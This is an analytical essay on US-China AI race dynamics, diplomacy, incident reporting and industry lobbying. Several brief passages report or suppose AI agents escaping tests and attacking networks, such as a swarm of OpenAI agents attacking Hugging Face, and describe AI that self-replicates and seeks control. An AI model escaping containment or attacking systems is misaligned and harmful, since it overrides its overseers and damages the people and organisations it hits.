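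Real rivals are rarely level, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. It assumes that a state which races to victory has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Suppose that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe victory would be good, and that the winner takes everything. By the paper's formulas, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology, two level states are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. But if one has a lead that would give it an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest, it pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races whatever the leader does. The two states fear catastrophe equally and differ only in their places in the race. The leader can probably win while being careful, whereas the laggard's best hope is to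 cut corners.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar division between leader and follower in a game that unfolds over time. They model two companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster grows as the most capable AI moves further ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Under restraint, a company that is ahead stops some distance beyond the safe level, while the one behind races to catch up.

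### *Racing to the Precipice*

The risk in the two-state game is fixed in advance, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) it comes from the competitors' own decisions about safety. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

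A team that succeeds gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

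The next table shows the probability of disaster, as a percentage, under their formulas with µ = 2. At this value, the gap in capability between two teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Rivals and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
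| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more rivals, more enmity and, surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell when cutting precautions would change who wins.

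There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is more likely to be strong enough to stay ahead while being careful. If both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

Enmity and the number of serious competitors can both change within a few years. In this model, a government could therefore become less careful even if it still thought a disaster would be just as bad. This is how rivalry would act as a political source of disagreement.

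The finding about knowledge is harder to apply to governments. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite result, that restraint is harder to sustain when competitors can temporarily hide their newest capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, so each can hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same. Their model is the better guide to diplomacy because states deal with each other for decades. Armstrong's may be the better guide to the last months of a close race, when nobody expects another round.

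### Why a government may deny a risk it believes in

A government can take the danger seriously and still race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superhuman AI if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese superhuman AI just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China can control it. Such a government would build the AI despite seeing a one in ten chance that doing so would destroy humanity. Saying so in public would hurt the government in at least three ways.

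First, an admission invites demands for restraint. If a government says its AI programme could kill millions of people, other states can ask what it plans to do about the danger and propose inspections. Even an honest government may dislike inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a state's military secrets.

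Admitting the risk also weakens support for racing at home, where a government may need voters to accept data centres, subsidies and light regulation. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A leader who wants to race has reason to avoid that acknowledgement, since opponents at home could use it too.

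Finally, a rival may read the admission as weakness. In the game of chicken, a state races if it expects the other to hold back. A government that sounds frightened may therefore encourage its rival to race, and end up with a payoff of −15 when it might have had 5.

A public denial is thus poor evidence of what a government believes, and even poorer evidence of its nation's values. Silence about details is poor evidence too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how the United States shared technology for controlling nuclear launches with the Soviet Union, because safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer. It did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness. AI safety research raises a similar problem, since a test of whether a model can hack could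 help a rival train one that can. RAND suggests starting with less revealing subjects, such as how to report incidents.

### Why a government may exaggerate the risk

Governments also have reasons to emphasize the danger, at least abroad. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that persuades its rival to hold back while it races gets 5 instead of −8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for racing implies two priorities for a state, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow down its competitors. Warnings about catastrophe can serve the second, but this is difficult because the government's own voters hear them too.

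A state that is behind in AI has less to lose than the leader by warning about the risk. A limit on the most capable models binds the leader first, and a pause gives everyone else time to catch up. The laggard in Roussel's model would gain if the leader paused, even though it does not intend to pause itself. Its appeals for restraint could be sincere, but insincere appeals would sound the same.

The leading country can also make a self-serving proposal, by suggesting that all countries keep their current positions. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering" and that the state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay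 a "Cold War playbook". Amodei does not speak for the US government, but a government that made the same offer could expect the same suspicion.

This suspicion does most harm in a stag hunt. Two governments that see risks of 15 and 20 percent would gain by telling each other so, because each will hold back if it is confident that the other will. But a government that sees risks of 5 and 8 percent, and means to race, would say the same thing. An admission is therefore credible only if it comes with something a racing state would refuse, such as inspections or a limit on its own developers. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) accordingly recommends a course between naive trust in Chinese overtures on safety and treating every exchange as a contest.

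### Race narratives and the reply to them

If each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a story about the other can change the outcome. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of race narratives from those of an actual race, which include neglect of safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. It looks for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) argued that a country has less to fear from falling behind than from a perceived race that makes everyone deploy unsafe systems.

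The stag hunt shows how this could happen. One government estimates the probability that its rival is racing as q. At risks of 15 and 20 percent, its average payoff is −25q if it holds back and −5(1 − q) − 20q, or −5 − 15q, if it races. These are equal when q is one half, so a government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to race will race too, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same. A false story could therefore start a real race between two states that both wanted to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the story would not change either state's choice, because both race anyway.

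Some of the people who describe AI as a competition benefit from that description. CSET's *Mainframes* found that the Americans who most often used it in order to spur others to action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Their interest is a reason to examine the description closely, though it does not make the description false.

Defenders of racing reply that the competition is real and that restraint would give the rival the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an influential 2024 essay that liberty would not survive if China built human-level AI first, and he called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Even Brakel, who argues for cooperation in *Panda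 vs. Eagle* (2024), concedes that it would be foolish if China raced ahead regardless.

People who cite rivalry as a reason against restraint are right that competition exists. By April 2025, according to Brundage and Werner, Chinese developers tended to match the best American systems within months. They are also right that a country that holds back alone does worse in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. But under most proposed treaties, both sides would hold back together, so the disadvantage of stopping alone is an objection only if the other side would cheat unnoticed. The dispute then depends more on whether inspectors could detect cheating than on whether the race is real.

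The case for racing also depends on how much the winner would gain, and it is strongest if the first state to build very powerful AI can dominate the others permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could, and Brundage and Werner think the United States can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. If they are right, the winner would gain less than the race narrative implies. Continued competition from China makes it dangerous for the United States to stop alone, but it also reduces what the United States could gain by racing.

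### What the game leaves out

The two-state game treats each country as one person who knows the risks. Roussel and colleagues admit that a governing party also plays a second game, to stay in power, and that elections every four years reward decisions with quick results. A president might give full weight to G, which could arrive before the next election, and very little to a catastrophe that might come ten years later. A new president may also have different estimates. Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's executive order as a sign that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but Trump had revoked it more than a year before their paper appeared.

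Governments can also be wrong about the technology or about each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. But if one state estimates the risks at 5 and 8 percent while the other estimates them at 15 and 30, the first races and the second holds back. They would disagree because their technical advisers did, and new evidence could bring them to agree without changing anyone's values.

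The game assumes that G is 10 and L is 100. A society that cared more about national greatness might put G higher, and one that cared more about future generations might put L higher. The example shows that states with identical values can take different positions, but China and the United States may still have different values.

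## What Washington and Beijing have acknowledged

American and Chinese leaders have told each other several times since 2024 that AI can be dangerous, but neither government has promised the other that it will restrict its own developers. Their talks have continued, with one long break, through a change of American president, a dispute over chips and American accusations of theft, so both governments seem to find them useful, though perhaps for different reasons.

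### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify compliance. However, the agreement did specify a decision that AI must not make, which the Bletchley and Seoul texts had not done.

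The talks then lapsed for a year and a half. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the political scientist Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington had advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", a phrase that also describes much of what followed on AI.

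On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This gives AI a place in a series of talks that had already reached its eighth round, but the officials involved deal mainly with tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the discussions on AI.

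Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, puts them seventh, just before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to that term. The Chinese list, however, calls it an "AI Dialogue". Kratsios warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

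Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

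The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

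If Bessent is right, the two leaders have extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A human who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is also "involved", so it is unclear how much the promise requires.

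### The incident channel

If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital network, officials in Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. With a prompt message, Beijing could tell them it was an accident and help them stop it. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a mechanism for sending such messages does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

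The message will get through only if the company notices the escape and tells its government, an official decides the incident is serious enough to report, and someone in Washington answers and believes it. The two governments have not publicly settled any of this. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for reporting and responding, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

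Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. AI adds a difficulty because companies will usually learn of an incident before governments do. When a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a government channel could have carried a warning only after OpenAI had given one. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were the missing element in the American proposal.

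### What Chinese officials say at home and abroad

At the White House in September, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Xi was almost repeating what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible power.

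The phrase is older than that week. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and he said much the same in Shenzhen, so he did not invent the idea to embarrass Trump. But officials can repeat a stock phrase for years without acting on it.

Chinese technical bodies have been more explicit than Xi. In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework describes AI that might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, and AI that could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These dangers are similar to those in Biden's 2023 order, but the framework is non-binding guidance.

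Chinese rules that bind companies mostly have aims other than preventing catastrophe. The state has long regulated algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A TC260 standard for generative AI services calls for a range of tests before and during use. The standard mentioned AI that writes malware. A 2024 version also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference.

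These texts are also hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When an English translation has Xi warning of AI's "safety risks", he may mean a model that escapes its developers' control, a foreign cyberattack, or text that threatens public order.

The next table separates what each government has said from the rules it applies at home and from what it has promised the other.

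| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words in late 2026 | AI must always remain under human control | Trump calls the existential threat a "hoax"; Bessent speaks of guarding against shared risks |
| Domestic rules | Compulsory tests and controls, mainly on content | Voluntary review before release; voluntary company pledges; occasional use of export controls |
| Promises to the other country | Human control of nuclear use; talks; an incident channel; perhaps human involvement in major military operations | The same |

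The US and Chinese governments have promised each other the same few things, though Xi and Trump sound far apart and their domestic rules differ. Neither government has announced a joint limit on what developers may build. Scientists from both countries went further in unofficial meetings, proposing "red lines" against AI that replicates autonomously or deceives regulators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more modest suggestion to the Security Council in September, that governments first ban the use of AI to make biological weapons and then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

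### A comparison of 44 policy documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines what each country tells its own people, rather than leaders' speeches, which are a small sample and worded for other leaders. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from 2023 or later. They took government texts from a database of digital policy and a report by the safety organisation Concordia AI, and added white papers and model descriptions from leading companies. They excluded international declarations, court decisions, think-tank reports and local rules, but made an exception for two widely discussed drafts of a Chinese AI law.

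Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they concerned. Two of them then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each subject and settled differences by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of it reflected different concerns.

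They found strong overlap on only two risks: unreliable systems and a lack of information for users. They also found strong overlap on two methods: using AI itself to improve safety and bringing officials, companies and experts together. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, testing, outside audits and licensing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

Catastrophic risk falls mainly under "dangerous capabilities", which they rated moderate. Within that category the countries' concerns differed a good deal:

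| Danger | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Frequent mentions, with attention to how much AI adds to what people could already do | Fewer mentions, often under forbidden content |
| Cyberattack | Autonomous hacking; gains by adversaries | AI that writes malware |
| Loss of control | Much discussed | Some signs of concern |
| Mass persuasion | A concern of AI companies | Little direct discussion, though older rules cover algorithms that sway opinion |

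A state-linked Chinese institute, for example, tested models for content about hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography. Such a test shows whether a model will produce forbidden text. Biden had instead asked officials to find out whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. A model that refuses every question about nerve gas could pass the Chinese test and still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who could remove its safeguards. Two governments could therefore agree to "test dangerous models" without realizing that they meant different tests.

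The sample is also unbalanced. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in Biden's order, while companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. Some of the overlap is therefore between the White House and Alibaba or Tencent, although the researchers reasonably reply that large companies influence national policy and show how rules work in practice. The researchers relied on discussion to keep their labels consistent and did not measure how often different readers would have chosen the same label.

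Trump revoked Biden's order seven months after Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis, and much of the American half of the agreement lost its force, which showed how quickly one side could withdraw. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged the change in the published version and expected American interests in technological leadership, chip controls and diplomacy to persist. Agreement on paper could not show how much either government would give up to keep its word, or whether it would let the other verify that it had.

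### Chips, distillation and "denial of technology"

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so its developer gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind it. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is standard, but American companies' terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

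The dispute gives American officials another reason to worry that sharing safety tests could help a rival, a concern RAND also raised. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the two sides start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

The United States also limits China's access to advanced AI chips. By November 2026 the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier. Bessent said China was ordering few of them as it tried to build its own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

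Chinese officials see the same policy as an attempt to keep their country behind. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant rejecting a zero-sum game and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). When a reporter asked the foreign ministry in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the ministry's spokeswoman replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

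Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation for AI cooperation, made the complaint more directly, telling the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, gave the council some evidence for this view. When his team tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model. His company's business depends on open models, but the episode shows that restricting a capability can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

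### Sincere concern or strategic advantage?

China's cooperative statements about AI could reflect real worry, or they could be a way to slow the Americans, obtain chips and impress other countries. If the worry is real, we would expect Chinese officials to express it at home as well as abroad, and to accept rules that burden Chinese companies. If they mainly want an advantage, we would expect them to propose measures that burden the Americans more, and to neglect the danger where foreigners can't see.

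China's domestic documents are the best evidence that its concern about AI is sincere. A Chinese standards committee gains little abroad by describing self-replicating AI in a technical text, and Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about loss of control in documents meant mainly for Chinese readers. Beijing also has its own reason to fear AI that escapes control, since the Communist Party is reluctant to tolerate anything powerful outside its supervision.

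Evidence of strategic motives is just as easy to find. One of Xi's main requests in Washington was looser chip controls, and Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. As the incentive model predicts, a country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint. But China would want chips whether or not it feared catastrophe, so the request is weak evidence about its fears. The removal of chemical and biological weapons from the draft standard is harder to reconcile with sincere concern, because no American demand explains it. But the drafters may have moved the subject elsewhere, since the governance framework of the same year covers it.

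Chinese leaders probably both fear losing control of AI and want to catch up, and they have not yet had to choose between the two in public. They would face that choice if a Chinese company wanted to release the weights of a model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. Open models are one of China's main attractions for other countries, so stopping the release would mean giving up some of that appeal. That would be stronger evidence that they fear losing control than another speech on the subject.

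Washington's record is no easier to interpret. Biden warned of catastrophe and required American companies to report on their models, as a worried government should. But his Commerce Department also expanded the chip controls four times, so Chinese officials could question his sincerity as Americans question Xi's. Trump's statements conflict with his administration's diplomacy. On the day of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also", four days after his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel.

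That proposal could serve American interests, since Washington would learn about Chinese accidents while keeping its chip controls. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race, and expected tighter controls whatever happened. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all recently disclosed incidents. If the channel were run honestly, the United States would have had to report embarrassing failures to its main rival, perhaps more often than China would. This makes the offer more credible than Trump's dismissal of the danger would suggest. But without a definition of an incident, Washington could still avoid the embarrassment by not reporting.

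American language about catastrophe changed with the president, but the chip controls that Trump began in 2020 continued under both parties. Party politics explains the change in language better than it explains the controls, which more likely stem from rivalry with China. China's language has changed much less since 2023. That steadiness could reflect a lasting cultural outlook on technology and order, but it could also reflect political circumstances, since Xi has been in power throughout and China has remained behind the United States in AI. Seeing whether China's language changes under a new leader, or after China takes the lead in AI, would help distinguish the cultural explanation from the political one more than another summit would.

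## How industrial interests shape national positions

In the game between two racing states, the winning state collects the prize. In practice, companies and their investors collect much of it first, so they have a stake in how much their government restrains them. They can influence that decision in at least four ways.

The most important industrial influence on a government's position may be the investment it hopes to attract. A government that expects AI to bring data centres, jobs and tax revenue has a reason to avoid rules that could send that investment elsewhere, even if no company lobbies it. Companies can also lobby officials and fund election campaigns, which wins them access to sympathetic politicians and may intimidate opponents.

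Governments also depend on companies for knowledge. Developers usually learn what a new model can do before officials see it, and a ministry with few experts has to start from the developer's account. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, complained that Trump's officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Relying on companies can raise officials' alarm as well as calm it. For example, Anthropic's account of Mythos did more than any official study to put hacking on the president's agenda.

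Finally, a government may want a *national champion*, a domestic company that can compete with leading foreign companies. Ministers then tend to treat costs to the company as costs to the country.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

Europe offers the best-documented case of national champions influencing their governments' positions. In November 2023 the European Union was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. On 9 November, several participants in a technical committee meeting of the Council, where the member governments negotiate, objected to any such rules. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes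 the setback to a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies.

The week before, all three governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, warning of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They now opposed binding rules for the class that includes those models.

The three governments set out their alternative in an informal joint paper, described in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would follow codes of conduct, which would bind any company that signed up but carry no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Stricter rules would apply only to risky applications. In Fortune's (2023) example, they would have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it. The policy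 was meant to help European companies, but it would also have exempted the leading American company's model from the stricter rules.

Two young companies, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, argued publicly against regulating foundation models, TIME reported. Both feared that the rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch and enthusiastic support from the German government. Mistral had put its co-founder Cédric O, who was Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, in charge of its lobbying.

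The timing supports the view that industrial interests mattered. Large American companies had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act throughout its development, with far more money than European companies had, but France, Germany and Italy pushed to weaken it only once European companies had the same complaint. In the seven months since Mistral was founded, France had gained an AI company worth protecting, while French attitudes to the state and to risk had hardly changed.

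The evidence that companies changed governments' positions is incomplete. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, both describe company pressure, but neither cites a minister who admitted yielding to it. The governments may already have agreed with the companies. A general wish for investment explains Italy's position better than support for a national champion does, since neither company was Italian.

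The companies did not win outright, either. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI policy, the negotiations nearly collapsed, and more than 36 hours of talks ended in a compromise. The compromise kept binding rules in tiers, with extra duties for models that pose a systemic risk. The Parliament had held out for such rules. The same European publics elect both the Parliament and the national governments, so whatever outlook on risk those publics share cannot explain why the two disagreed.

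### From extinction to investment

Macron's government had resisted binding rules well before the Paris summit of February 2025, where he presented AI mainly as an opportunity. He announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments for France and promoted the country's nuclear power as a reason to build data centres there, changing Trump's slogan about drilling for oil to "plug baby, plug". CSIS noted that when he described a European model of AI to investors, he chose the protection of intellectual property, creativity and children. Since 2020 the European Commission had based its approach on fundamental rights, trustworthiness and human-centred AI. Macron's choice of different principles suggests that the Commission's may not be deep European values.

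Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, changed her emphasis more sharply. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted a warning by AI scientists and executives that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In Paris seventeen months later, she said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and that Europe wanted a place in the race. She announced €50 billion on top of €150 billion pledged by a group of more than 60 European providers, investors and industrial companies.

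Neither leader had left office, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. Party politics may still have contributed in von der Leyen's case, because she won a second term in 2024 from a Parliament that had moved to the right. But a leader who wants companies to invest in AI has a reason not to dwell on extinction, whatever her party. Rivalry gave von der Leyen the same reason, since Europe was behind both the United States and China. Industrial interest and rivalry are hard to separate because the government responded to both by trying to attract capital.

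Her position later changed, even though Europe still wanted the investment. She endorsed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and France organised the Security Council's session that month on malicious use and loss of control, as Roytburg reported. By then, AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked a company with a French chief executive. Industrial interest may have made catastrophic risk a lower priority in 2025 without removing the concern.

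### What American companies spend

The United States has much better spending records because companies must disclose what they pay for federal lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds up the latest disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports Meta's. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* relays the Financial Times' figures for the first half of the year.

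Much larger sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates the total donations. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) uses federal election records to trace where the two main networks spent their money.

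| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by Meta, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million | POGO |
| Lobbying by Google, January to June 2026 | about $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Lobbying by Microsoft, January to June 2026 | about $5 million | Digi.no |
| Lobbying by Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
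| Lobbying by OpenAI, January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| Gifts to AI political groups before the 2026 elections | over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Spending by the two networks in primary elections | $50.7 million | Sledge |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia increased their lobbying spending by 61 percent in a year. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together still spent less than Google in the first half of 2026.

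The election money came from opposing sides. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, a network that started in August 2025. Amodei donated to its rival, Public First, which supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that the money did not go into elections.

The two networks spent $21.3 million of the $50.7 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill on AI. He lost the Democratic primary in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. In other races, the industry showed little loyalty to either party. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that AI super PACs praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and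 a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Donors who back both parties presumably care more about AI policy than about which party wins.

These figures show how much the companies think is at stake, but very little about what they obtained. Bores might have lost anyway. Companies also spend more when they expect regulation, so the strictness of the rules that follow doesn't by itself show whether the spending worked. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Money for a candidate who is almost certain to win is unlikely to change the result, though it may make the candidate more willing to listen to the donors afterwards.

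The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. To test this, researchers would have to compare similar politicians who did and did not receive AI money, before and after they voted on AI. Visible spending can also backfire. Sledge interprets the low spending in contested races as a sign that the industry realised how unpopular it had become, and Bores said the money spent on his race had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

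The administration's conduct in June 2026 also counts against the idea that the industry simply bought the policy it wanted. The industry had bet heavily on Trump's promise to leave it alone, but then faced a system for vetting models and restrictions on particular releases. PYMNTS, citing Politico, reports that some in the industry missed Biden's approach. It also reports that representatives hesitated to ask the White House what its policy was for fear of provoking export controls, a caution that would be unusual for lobbyists with a firm hold on a government.

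### Companies that asked for rules

Governments do not simply follow their industries. The American government did not become more willing to slow AI development in September 2026, even though much of the industry asked it to. Pressure had been building inside the companies since July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

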